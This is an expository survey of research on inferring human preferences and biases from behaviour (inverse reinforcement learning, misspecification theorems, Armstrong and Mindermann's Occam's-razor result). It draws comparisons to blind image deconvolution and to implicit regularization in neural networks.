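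Random noise poorly describes mistakes that lean in one direction. If someone smokes every day but wants to quit, we would infer from a noise model that he prefers smoking. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) use this example in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They gave their program a short list of possible biases and had it infer the biases and preferences together.

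The main bias on the list is hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. With k = 1 and one-day steps, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to her today. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because they are worth $3.44 and $3.23 to her today. When day 30 comes, she changes her mind and prefers the $100. A "naive" person doesn't foresee this change, while a "sophisticated" one does and plans around it. The program also allowed for false beliefs about which restaurants were open, and for Boltzmann noise.

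In one of their examples, Alice walks towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats there instead. Another branch of the doughnut shop was closer to where she started, so she can't simply have wanted doughnuts. Suppose, as a simplification, that she reaches the shop after three steps and would reach the café after five, with k = 1. At the start she divides the doughnuts' value by 4 and the café's by 6, so she heads for the café only if it is worth more than 1.5 times as much as the doughnuts. At the shop door the doughnuts are immediate and the café is two steps away, so she gives in only if the café is worth less than 3 times as much. Her choices therefore show that she values the café between 1.5 and 3 times as much as the doughnuts, even though she ate the doughnuts. With k = 3 the range would be 1.6 to 7.

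Evans and colleagues then showed the program three walks by one person. She ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, when she took a longer route that avoided the shop. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A model that didn't allow for time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the trip to the café as noise. The 0.59 depends partly on the prior, since it rose when the researchers made high noise less likely in advance.

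Evans and colleagues checked this result by asking 50 people the same question, and 54% said that she preferred the café. They present this as agreement with the program, but the 95% margin of error for 50 people is about 14 percentage points, so the answers are also compatible with an even split. Agreement with human judges wouldn't prove the program right, because the judges don't know the person's preferences either, and the paper calls for a better standard.

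A program that assumes a fixed list of human biases will mistake a bias that isn't on the list for one that is, or for a preference. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still finishes late because she underestimated the work. A program that accounts only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing, and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

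### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner itself. They trained a neural network, which takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy, to reproduce the behaviour of simulated people. Data alone can't separate the planner from the reward, so they assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments, and then tried two further assumptions separately. The first was that the true rewards are known for 7,000 of the 8,000 examples. The program learned the planner from these and used it to infer the remaining rewards. The second was that people are close to optimal, with no rewards known. Here the program started with a network trained to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

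The tests used 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. The researchers simulated twelve people: an optimal planner, five biased ones (short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, and naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters), and a version of each of these six with Boltzmann noise. To score an inferred reward function, they planned optimally for it and measured what percentage of the maximum true reward the plan collected. They also checked how well each program predicted a person's actions after the grid's walls had moved.

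| Assumption about the planner | True reward collected, average over all twelve | Correct predictions for the optimal planner |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, imitated by the network | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Boltzmann, imitated by the network | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learned, with some rewards known | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learned, starting close to optimal | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learned, with neither assumption | 2.6% | 72.4% |
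| Fixed, computed exactly | 71.9% | 25.7% |

The program with neither assumption made the best predictions and recovered almost nothing of what the simulated people wanted. It could attribute their behaviour to almost anything, and it didn't need to attribute it to the reward to predict accurately. Starting the planner close to optimal regularizes it, as Shah and colleagues point out. This raised the score from 2.6% to 86.4% but made the predictions worse, so a researcher choosing by predictions alone would have picked the wrong program.

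Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning biases was "dwarfed" by the loss of accuracy from using a neural network to plan. Their figures support this only for the six people without noise. For them, the exact planner collected an average of 95.8% of the reward, and the program that was given some rewards collected 86.6%. For the six noisy people, the exact planner averaged 48.1% and the other program 92.5%. The exact planner did well for people with systematic biases, and failed mainly when they also behaved randomly and it didn't allow for randomness. However, all these people were simulated, and the program that was given some rewards needed exact rewards for 7,000 examples, which researchers rarely have for real people.

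Occasionally a real person's reward is obvious enough to serve this purpose. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis by Axel Anderson, Rust and others, which assumes that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing. With the reward fixed, the researchers could infer what the players believed about their serves, and they attributed poor choices of serve to distorted beliefs. Few things people value are as easy to specify as winning a game of tennis. Rawat and Rust's survey, published in August 2026, still finds relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who are not fully rational.

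### When the model of the person is wrong

A model of human behaviour is misspecified if it differs from how the person really behaves, and every such model is misspecified to some degree. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors are harmless when data are unlimited. Let g be the true planner, f the assumed one and R the true reward function. The observer sees the policy g(R) and infers a reward function R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). In one version of their definition, f is robust to g if R′ always ranks all policies in the same order as R.

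They prove that two reward functions rank policies in the same order exactly when three kinds of change can turn one into the other: potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average reward. An error is therefore harmless only if it has the same effect as changing the reward in these ways. Shaping and moving reward between outcomes don't affect a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour, and multiplying her rewards by a positive number has the same effect as multiplying β by that number. So for ranking policies, the only harmless error in the Boltzmann model is a wrong but positive β. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a similar result for the maximum entropy model, where the only harmless error is a wrong weight on the bonus for randomness.

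Other errors, such as assuming the wrong discount factor γ, can lead to wrong predictions. Suppose someone is equally likely to take a treat worth 1 today or a cake tomorrow. If γ is 0.9, the cake is worth 1.11 to her, and if γ is 0.5, it is worth 2. If her true γ is 0.5 but an observer assumes 0.9, the observer will expect her to prefer something worth 1.5 to the cake when both are available today, although she actually prefers the cake.

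The test is strict, because ranking even one pair of policies in the wrong order counts as a failure, even if the two are almost equally good. If we only want to know which option is best in a one-off choice, the person only needs to pick the best option more often than any other, since the Boltzmann model always ranks the most frequent choice first. The woman who preferred the café but ate doughnuts two times out of three fails even this weaker condition.

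*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) instead measures errors by their size. Suppose a person's policy may differ from the model's prediction by a small distance δ, and we want the inferred reward function to lie within a distance ε of the true one. The paper proves that no continuous planner, including the Boltzmann planner, can guarantee this for any ε or δ.

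Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They describe reward learning as an inverse problem, and cite earlier work on Bayesian inverse problems in which two similar models led to opposite conclusions. Their first theorem shows that reward learning carries the same danger. When actions are continuous, then for any model and any set of recorded actions, there is a person who behaves almost as the model predicts but whose inferred reward has a squared error of more than half the largest possible value. They construct this person by changing her behaviour at exactly the recorded actions and almost nowhere else, which they argue real biases are unlikely to do.

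Their second theorem rules out such cases by assuming that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards as the reward parameters change, with a curvature of at least c. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better must never lead her to prefer vanilla. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most

(2/c) × D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, here the person's true behaviour and the model's prediction. A better model therefore guarantees a smaller maximum error.

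The guarantee can be loose. Suppose β is 1, the true reward gap leads a person to pick A 73% of the time, and the model predicts 67% for that gap. D is then about 0.0084. If the possible rewards include gaps so large that they would pick A 99% of the time, c can't be more than 0.0099, because their choices hardly respond to reward at that point. The theorem then allows an error of up to 1.3 in the reward gap, while the real error is about 0.29 if the model is off by the same amount in log-odds for every gap.

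Hong and colleagues tested their more hopeful result on grid worlds and a lunar-landing video game, using simulated biases and data from human players, and found that small errors in the model didn't lead to large errors in the reward. They also give a simple navigation example where the condition for this result fails, so the condition has to be checked for each kind of bias. They assume throughout that the data identify a single reward, which sets aside the ambiguity from potential shaping.

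The theorems of 2022 and 2024 can both hold for a Boltzmann-rational person because a small error in the numbers can reverse a ranking. With β = 1, someone who picks A 50.1% of the time has a reward gap of 0.004, and someone who picks it 49.9% of the time has a gap of −0.004. These gaps differ by only 0.008, but the ranking is reversed. If β really is 1, the person loses very little reward from such a reversal. But if she chooses so carelessly that β is 0.001, the same percentages correspond to gaps of 4 and −4.

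### When irrational behaviour reveals more

Departures from rationality can also help an observer who models them correctly. In an example from *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), someone stands near a hole with a reward on either side. A rational person walks away from the hole whatever the rewards are, so her behaviour doesn't show which is larger. An optimist takes the risk and goes for the larger one.

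Suppose the rewards are 4 and 1, and trying for either carries a 50% chance of falling in, which has a value of −10. On average, trying for the larger reward brings 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 10 = −3, so a rational person stays away. An optimist who puts the chance of falling in at 10% expects 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6 from the larger reward and −0.1 from the smaller, so she tries for the larger. An observer who knows about her optimism learns which reward she values more, but one who thinks she is rational will conclude that this reward is worth more than 10 to her, since nothing less would justify the risk.

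The rational planner gives the same policy for many different rewards, while the optimistic planner gives different policies for them. Noise can also help distinguish rewards. If someone always picks A over B, her choices show only that A is better, but if she chooses with Boltzmann noise, how often she picks B indicates how much better A is. Hong and colleagues summarize Chan as finding that knowing the type of a person's irrationality can allow better inference than an optimal person's behaviour would.

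### People who are still learning what they like

All of these planners stay the same over time, but people often discover what they like by trying things. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a service that recommends films to someone who is still finding out which genres she enjoys. The service sees what she watches but not how much she enjoys it. They prove what the service can learn under two different assumptions about her.

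The weaker assumption is that she has no regret in the long run. Her regret is the total reward she would have earned by always taking the best action, minus what she earned. This assumption allows any mistakes, as long as her average regret per step shrinks to zero. To predict her best action, it is enough to guess whatever she did last time. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from following these guesses is at most 1 more than her regret.

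Nothing more is possible in general. Suppose she watches a thriller every night. She has no regret whether thrillers are worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, or she likes all genres equally. No method can tell these cases apart, so for at least one of them the error in the inferred rewards never shrinks. If the service ran out of thrillers, it would have no basis for choosing what to offer her instead.

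The stronger assumption is that she is Boltzmann-rational with respect to her current estimates of the rewards, and that these estimates approach the truth. The service can then estimate the rewards by counting how often she has taken each action so far, taking logarithms and dividing by β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if her estimates improve fast enough, the average error of this method goes to zero. Her choices still can't determine an additive constant in the rewards, which the researchers remove by fixing the sum of the rewards. When actions have later consequences, the method recovers the value of each action, including what follows from it, rather than the reward itself.

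Suppose she picks at random between A and B for the first 100 choices and then picks A 73% of the time, with β = 1. After 1,000 choices she has picked A about 708 times, which gives an estimated reward gap of 0.89. After 10,000 choices the estimate is 0.99, close to the true value of 1. Her early experiments affect the estimate less as the record grows.

Rare actions are a problem here too, because the error bound is inversely proportional to the probability of the least likely action. If she picks one genre 1% of the time, the bound is fifty times larger than if she picked it half the time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also acknowledge that the Boltzmann assumption is unrealistic given human limits. To choose with exactly the Boltzmann probabilities, she would need perfect estimates of every action's value, including actions she almost never takes.

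## Can a preference for simple explanations find what people value?

To infer rewards without knowing any of them in advance, Shah and colleagues had to assume that people are close to rational. A weaker assumption is Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the facts is the most likely to be true. Scientists in every field use it, and it makes no claim about people in particular. If it could separate a person's values from her biases, an observer would not need a theory of human rationality.

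Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a preference for simple explanations can't find what people value. They describe this preference as a form of regularization, so they draw the connection with inverse problems themselves.

### Every reward function fits every policy

Their observer knows the environment and the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. No real observer could know this much, and further watching can't teach her anything. She has to split the policy π into a planner p and a reward function R for which p(R) = π. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and any rule that turns a reward function into a policy counts as a planner.

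Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner maps the reward function to π. They prove this in one line by choosing the planner that returns π for every reward function.

Suppose, for example, that the commuter takes the canal on dry days and the street on wet ones, and consider only which route she prefers in each kind of weather. There are four possible sets of preferences and four possible policies. A planner assigns a policy to each set of preferences, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible planners and 1,024 planner-reward pairs. Her policy is compatible with 256 of these pairs, 64 for each set of preferences. If all the pairs were equally likely at the start, the observer can rule out three quarters of them but learns nothing about what she prefers.

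The null space here is much larger than the one left by potential shaping, most of which a second environment could remove. Any change to the reward function can't be detected from behavior as long as the planner changes to compensate, and adding more environments doesn't help.

A machine that acts on so little knowledge can do great harm. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that when a machine receives a corrupted reward signal, every policy has at least half the maximum possible regret, or missed reward, under some reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the bound to planners in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). A NIPS reviewer of that paper saw little difference between the two theorems, since an unknown planner hides the reward just as an unknown corruption does.

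We can derive the bound by comparing a reward function R with its negative. If we measure a policy's total reward by R, its regret under R is the distance from that total to the best possible total, and its regret under −R is the distance to the worst. These distances add up to the full range from worst to best, so at least one is half the range or more. If A is worth 1 and B is worth −1, or the reverse, a machine that always picks A may have a regret of 2, the maximum. Tossing a coin guarantees a regret of 1, and no policy can guarantee less. The bound describes the worst case and doesn't show how likely it is.

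### Simple explanations that reveal nothing

Theorems of this kind usually stop mattering once some hypotheses are treated as more likely than others. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore add a simplicity prior based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a short loop can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly needs a program about a million bits long. In the usual form of the prior, each extra bit of program length halves the weight of a hypothesis.

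They then construct three pairs that fit any policy. They call these degenerate, because each one merely repackages the behaviour.

| Planner | Reward function | How it describes the commuter | What a machine would do to maximize this reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns her actual policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and walks as she does anyway | Anything at all |
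| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for what she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does | Keep her doing it |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for what she does, 0 for anything else | She hates what she does and always picks the worst action | Stop her doing it |

The greedy pair would do no harm if the machine only had to imitate her. Another NIPS reviewer made a similar objection, that regularized IRL performs well enough in practice without finding the true reward. But people often want a machine to do better than they do, and the greedy pair's reward function scores all her mistakes as successes.

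Two steps show that these pairs are nearly as simple as any compatible pair can be. Write K for Kolmogorov complexity. Anyone who has a compatible pair can recover the policy by running the planner on the reward function, which takes only a short extra program:

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c₁

Anyone who has the policy can build a degenerate pair from it with another short program:

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + c₂

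The first inequality holds for every compatible pair, including the simplest. Together, the two inequalities imply that a degenerate pair is at most c₁ + c₂ bits longer than the simplest one (Proposition 7 in the paper).

Proposition 8 concerns the planner-reward pair (p, R) that we want to find. If −p is the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative, then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, because the two reversals cancel. The reversed pair describes someone who wants the opposite of everything she seems to want and fails as reliably as she seems to succeed. It needs at most a few more symbols than the original. For a Boltzmann planner, one minus sign in front of β is enough to reverse the planner. If the prior gives both pairs the same weight, the average reward of every action is zero, so maximizing the average does not favor helping her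 over thwarting her.

Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, because its reward function is already as simple as possible. Similarly, limiting the complexity of the planner alone doesn't exclude the greedy pair, because its planner is already as simple as possible. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex excludes both pairs, but still allows a combination that uses the indifferent pair on dry days and the greedy pair on wet ones. Each new rule removes some degenerate pairs and leaves others that are almost as simple.

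Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting computing time as well as length doesn't rule out the indifferent pair, because running it takes about as long as running the policy. The greedy planner takes longer, since it has to check her policy once for every available action. But if it may read the program that computes the reward, it can recognize that the program contains her policy and run the policy only once, so the greedy pair isn't ruled out either.

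### The choice of language

Both propositions assume that the programming language is "reasonable", meaning that it can briefly express steps such as negation and taking a maximum. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that other languages exist. In a language where the single character 0 stands for the sensible pair, that pair is the simplest.

In most uses of Occam's razor, the freedom to choose a language does little harm. Changing the language changes program lengths by at most a constant, and Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) note in *Agents and Devices* that the resulting bias soon vanishes as evidence accumulates. A hypothesis that starts with too much weight loses it by making bad predictions. But compatible planner-reward pairs all make the same predictions, so evidence never changes their relative weights. Choosing a language that makes the sensible pair short therefore fixes the answer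 in advance, much as a penalty fixes the component in the null space.

### Is the sensible pair more complex?

Proposition 7 shows that nothing is much simpler than the degenerate pairs, but it doesn't show how complex the sensible pair is. Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair sensible if it is compatible with human judgements about what people want and where they go wrong. They conjecture that this pair's complexity is well above the minimum. They don't claim a proof, because that would require a formal definition of a sensible pair, which would probably solve the problem already.

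Their main argument is that a sensible pair contains a lot of information about mistakes, because p and R together determine how much reward the person loses in each situation. In the degenerate pairs this loss is always zero or the same at every step, but for a real person the pattern of losses is intricate. For example, Dan Ariely and colleagues found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. In a sensible pair, this effect has to count as a bias, but paying more for better chocolate does not. The pair also has to specify why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

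The sensible pair is more complex than the policy only if the policy does not already contain this information. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it does not, because people who see the same behaviour judge it differently. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which choice was rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle in decision theory, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Philosophers and economists have also looked for a simple procedure for inferring values from behaviour, but none has won general acceptance.

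An earlier version of the paper treated the extra complexity as a formal assumption. One NIPS reviewer called the assumption strong and unjustified, and asked for an upper bound on the constant in the propositions. If the constant is large, being "among the simplest" means little, because the number of pairs whose complexity is within that constant of the minimum grows exponentially with it. The reviewer accepted the explanation of the assumption in the authors' reply.

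A more serious weakness of the conjecture is that the shortest program for a person's policy might itself run the sensible planner on the sensible reward function. The brain is a product of evolution that pursues goals imperfectly, so describing the goals and the imperfections may be the most compact way to describe what it does. Suppose this program takes a million bits. The indifferent planner has to contain all of it, plus perhaps 50 bits of instructions to ignore the reward. Proposition 7 still holds, since 50 bits is little next to a million. But the prior gives the indifferent pair only 2⁻⁵⁰ of the sensible pair's weight, less than one part in a quadrillion, so a pair that is nearly as simple can still be almost certainly false.

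Armstrong and Mindermann's arguments don't exclude this possibility. A sensible pair carries information about biases, but that doesn't make it longer than the shortest program for the policy if that program carries the same information. Failed searches are also weak evidence against it, since nobody has searched through programs in order of length. But this shortcut requires the facts about human bias to follow in some simple way from the facts about human behaviour, and no one has shown how they do.

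Even if the shortcut exists, it doesn't remove the reversed pair, −p and −R. This pair need not be longer than the sensible one, so Occam's razor may not penalize it. For example, a program that adds a point for every pleasure and searches for the maximum is exactly as long as one that subtracts a point for every pleasure and searches for the minimum.

### Does the argument prove too much?

The same construction appears to work against Occam's razor in physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions. In one degenerate explanation, the universe starts empty and the only law is a list of everything that happens. In another, the initial conditions contain the whole list and the law does nothing. If such constructions discredit Occam's razor for human values, they should also discredit it for physics, where it seems to work.

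*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay by one of the paper's authors, compares explanations in physics with explanations of what people value. In its example, invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could favour Einstein's theory over the angels, but the choice has no practical consequences because an engineer can use either to make predictions. Two accounts of a person's values can also predict exactly the same behaviour, but a machine acting on one may do something very different from a machine acting on the other. A discussion below the essay gives the example of someone who drinks coffee every day and has never tried heroin. Perhaps she would rather do without coffee and her habit is the mistake. Or perhaps avoiding heroin is the mistake, since after trying it she would behave as if she wanted more.

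Besides predicting what will happen, physicists ask what would have happened under different conditions, and to answer that they need to separate laws from initial conditions. But the policy in Armstrong and Mindermann's model already covers every situation the person might face, so it specifies what she would have done in each one, though not what would have been good for her.

People sometimes use simplicity to judge each other's motives. Suppose a man says he wants to help the poor but gives little, and only when others are watching. We could credit him with generous values and a string of biases that get in their way, or we could say he wants to look generous. The second account is simpler, and many people would believe it. Now suppose a smoker says he wants to quit. The same reasoning would lead us to conclude that he likes smoking and says he wants to quit only to please his family.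 Many people would not accept that conclusion, so they must be using something besides simplicity.

### Evidence from speech and from inside the brain

Asking the smoker doesn't solve the problem, because what he says is also behaviour. The indifferent planner contains everything he would say, including "I wish I could quit" and "of course I have preferences". An observer who treats these sentences as reports about his reward function has to assume that people usually know what they want and tell the truth about it.

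Looking at how a person reaches decisions might reveal more about what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Bob can beat her only with four tens, which is unlikely given the cards, but he is betting very confidently. Alice calls, which fits two reward functions that are exact negatives of each other. If she wants money, she has judged from the cards that she will probably win. If she wants Bob to like her and would be glad to lose to him, she has judged from his betting that she will probably lose.

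The paper gives an algorithm for each case. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The second estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both lead to the same action, but someone reading the code can tell them apart at once. In an inverse problem, reading the code would be like measuring x − y when the existing data show only x + 2y. But the new measurement has its own forward map. The reader relies on variable names such as "card estimate", and because a brain has no such labels, someone first has to establish which neural activity represents a belief about cards and which represents wanting to win.

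### Scoring how well behaviour serves a goal

Researchers can ask how well a goal accounts for what someone does, instead of looking for the shortest explanation. Orseau and colleagues compare describing a moving object as a "device", which follows a rule that links inputs to outputs, with describing it as an "agent", which pursues a goal. Describing a falling stone as an agent works poorly, because a goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A program that plays the board game Go is easier to describe as an agent, since its goal of winning is easy to state and its rule consists of a huge list of numbers. A thermostat is about equally simple to describe either way.

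Orseau and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world with four coloured balloons as possible goals. An object in the grid is either a device or an agent. A device chooses its next move from its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which allows about 10¹⁴ different rules. An agent takes a best move towards its balloon, except for occasional errors. In one example, the object goes straight to the red balloon in ten steps, always facing the same kind of cell and with only one best move at each step. Their formulas give this path a probability of at least 1/44 for an agent and 6/1716 for a device. With even prior odds, the object is therefore an agent with probability at least about 87%.

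The method avoids the degenerate pairs because it fixes the planner. In the winning explanations, the agent takes the best move more often than not, and the four goals don't include "do whatever it does". When the authors consider all computable devices instead, something like the indifferent pair returns, because a device can contain a complete interpreter for agents. Describing an agent as a device therefore adds at most the length of that interpreter to the description. Penalizing slow devices weakens this result but creates the opposite risk, that everything looks like an agent, because the time agents spend planning isn't penalized. The authors suggest compensating by, for example, counting the length of each goal twice, which makes the factor of two effectively a regularization strength.

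*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) scores a candidate goal by how well it predicts behaviour. Suppose a mouse goes left when the cheese is on the left and right when it is on the right. An observer proposes that the mouse values getting the cheese, models how it would move if it were optimizing for that goal, and measures how accurately the model predicts its movements.

Researchers have also proposed a stricter test, which compares the complexity of the goal with that of the policy, counting computing time as well as length. A goal passes if every policy that serves it at least as well as the person's own policy is much more complex than the goal. The full version also counts the complexity of the agent's beliefs. "Win at chess" might pass, because the rules are short and good play is hard to compute. A reward for doing whatever the person does fails, because describing that reward takes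 as long as describing her policy. A reward of zero fails because even the simplest policy serves it perfectly. The reversed reward function also fails, because her behaviour serves it so badly that some trivial policy does better.

This is the only proposal here that rejects all the problem cases with a single rule, but the rule assumes that a person's behaviour serves their real goals well. If someone wants to quit smoking but smokes every day, the rule gives his real goal a low score. It is also unknown whether only one goal, or one family of similar goals, can pass. There is a conjecture that this is so, but its author doubts that it is true as originally worded.

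### A comparison with blurred photographs

Image processing has another problem with two unknowns. When a camera shakes, each point of the scene spreads into a small pattern called the blur kernel. The photograph y is the sharp image x blurred by the kernel k, plus noise. Recovering x when k is unknown is called blind deconvolution. According to *Revisiting Bayesian Blind Deconvolution* (2013), many pairs of image and kernel explain the photograph equally well.

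*Understanding and evaluating blind deconvolution algorithms* (Levin, Weiss and colleagues, 2009) explains why the obvious method fails. The method looks for the image and kernel that together fit the photograph and have the lowest penalty, but usually returns the photograph itself with a kernel that does nothing. This "no-blur" answer resembles the greedy pair, which takes the behaviour as the reward, so the planner distorts nothing. The paper does not make this comparison with human values, which holds only in part.

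The penalty in their study adds up the differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels, each raised to a power α, which is between 0.5 and 0.8 for natural images. It favours a sharp edge over a blurred one because one large difference adds less to the penalty than several small ones with the same total. With α = 0.5, a jump from 0 to 1 has a penalty of 1, and spreading it over four equal steps raises the penalty to 4 × √0.25 = 2. But blurring can also lower the penalty. A single bright pixel on a dark background has two jumps, with a total penalty of 2, and if blur spreads the pixel over four at a brightness of 0.25, the penalty falls to 2 × √0.25 = 1. Real photographs contain far more fine texture than clean edges. When Levin and colleagues blurred a photograph, the penalty favoured the sharp version in 3% of patches of 15 by 15 pixels, and in none of the larger patches of 45 by 45.

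They address this by estimating the kernel alone. For each possible kernel, they average over all the images that could have produced the photograph. They pick the kernel with the highest result and then use it to recover the image. The no-blur kernel allows only one image, the photograph itself. A real blur destroys detail, so many different images fit, and all of them count toward that kernel's result. They prove that this method finds the true kernel as the image grows, because a larger photograph provides more measurements of a kernel that stays the same size.

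Averaging over reward functions in the same way favours the indifferent planner by a factor of 4, whereas in photography it penalized the trivial answer. This is because all four sets of preferences on the commuter's list lead to her actual policy under the indifferent planner, but only one does under a rational planner. A simplicity prior cancels this advantage, since the indifferent planner has to specify one of four policies, which takes 2 bits and lowers its prior probability by a factor of 4. With more realistic behaviour, the result depends on whether her policy takes more bits to describe than her planner and values do, which is the question Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture addressed.

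Photography has no counterpart to the indifferent planner, because the only blur that turns every possible scene into the same photograph is a kernel of zeros, which would leave the picture black. It has no counterpart to the reversed pair either. Negating both the kernel and the image would mathematically give the same photograph, but light can't be negative, so Levin and colleagues consider only non-negative kernels. When inferring values, assuming that a person tends to choose what is better for her also rules out the reversed pair, but no law of physics supports that assumption.

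The remedy might carry over better if many people with different values shared one planner. An indifferent planner would have to contain each person's policy, while a sensible one would need only one description of human biases. But the proof for photographs also requires the images to come from a known distribution. Researchers can estimate that distribution from sharp photographs, but they have no collection of known reward functions from which to estimate how values vary.

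Cho and Lee (2017) later showed, in *Convergence Analysis of MAP based Blur Kernel Estimation*, that the joint method can work without averaging if α is very small and the regularization strength is suitable. In one example with α = 0.1, the true kernel scored about 52 and the no-blur kernel about 75 (lower is better). If the penalty is too weak, texture again gives the blurred image the better score, and if it is too strong, both images become flat and look the same. Cho and Lee also report that *Revisiting Bayesian Blind Deconvolution* recast the averaging method as a joint method with an unusual penalty, which ties together the image, the kernel and the noise. This makes averaging another form of regularization, and it works better for photographs.

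Cho and Lee could find good settings because they knew the true kernels for 672 test photographs. People's judgements about each other are the nearest thing to such a test for values. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly infer what others want and where they are being irrational, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which go beyond simplicity and weren't learned from observation.

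## What do neural networks settle when nobody has chosen a regularizer?

A neural network usually has far more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) than its training data can determine, so many settings of them fit the data equally well. Training still ends at one of these settings, even if nobody has added a penalty or stated a prior. *Deep learning* (2021) calls the tendency to reach some settings rather than others implicit regularization, because it is a by-product of the training algorithm. A penalty or a stated prior is explicit regularization, because someone chose it. Both are sources of inductive bias, which is whatever leads a learning system to one hypothesis when another fits the data equally well.

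### Gradient descent on one equation

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which starts from a guess and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For x + 2y = 4 the error is (x + 2y − 4)², and its gradient is

2(x + 2y − 4) × (1, 2)

Every step therefore runs along (1, 2) and changes y twice as much as x. If we start at (0, 0) with a step size of 0.05, the next guesses are (0.4, 0.8), (0.6, 1.2) and (0.7, 1.4). Each step halves the remaining distance to (0.8, 1.6), which is also the limit of the Tikhonov solution as λ goes to 0. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) derives the same result for linear problems in general, showing that training finds the smallest solution that fits the data exactly. The first guess, (0.4, 0.8), is the Tikhonov solution for λ = 5, so stopping training early has the effect of a penalty even when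 nobody has added one.

Gradient descent never moves along the null space direction (2, −1), so the final solution keeps the starting guess's component in that direction. Starting from (2, −1), it converges to (2.8, 0.6), the exact solution closest to that point.

The solution also depends on how the program stores the unknowns. Suppose it stores two numbers u and v and computes x = u² and y = v², which makes it a very small network with two layers. The gradient for each stored number is then proportional to the number itself, so growth compounds. If both start small, y ends up far larger than x, because v grows at twice the rate of u.

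| What the program stores | Starting values of (x, y) | Where very small steps lead |
|---|---|---|
| x and y | (0, 0) | (0.8, 1.6) |
| x and y | (2, −1) | (2.8, 0.6) |
| u and v | (0.0001, 0.0001) | (0.01, 1.99) |
| u and v | (1, 1) | (1.19, 1.41) |

All four answers fit the equation exactly. The third is almost (0, 2), the answer the absolute-value penalty gave, even though the program contains no absolute values.

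### How much is known about deep networks

Mathematicians have proved results like these mainly for networks whose output is a linear function of their input. According to *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks* (2019), fully connected linear networks and convolutional ones, which apply the same small filter at every position of an image, both reach a minimum-norm solution, but for different norms. The solution can also depend on the optimizer. *Implicit regularization and solution uniqueness in over-parameterized matrix sensing* (2018) cites work showing that, under certain assumptions, AdaGrad and Adam, which adapt the step size for each parameter, reach a different solution from plain gradient descent.

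Less is certain when the problem isn't linear in the parameters. *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017) studied how to reconstruct a table of numbers from a few measurements by writing the table as a product of two factors. Gradient descent tended to find tables with a low nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values), but the result depended on the step size and the starting point. The paper proved only for a special case that gradient descent reaches the minimum nuclear norm, and conjectured the rest. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (2020) questioned whether a norm is the right kind of description for deep networks.

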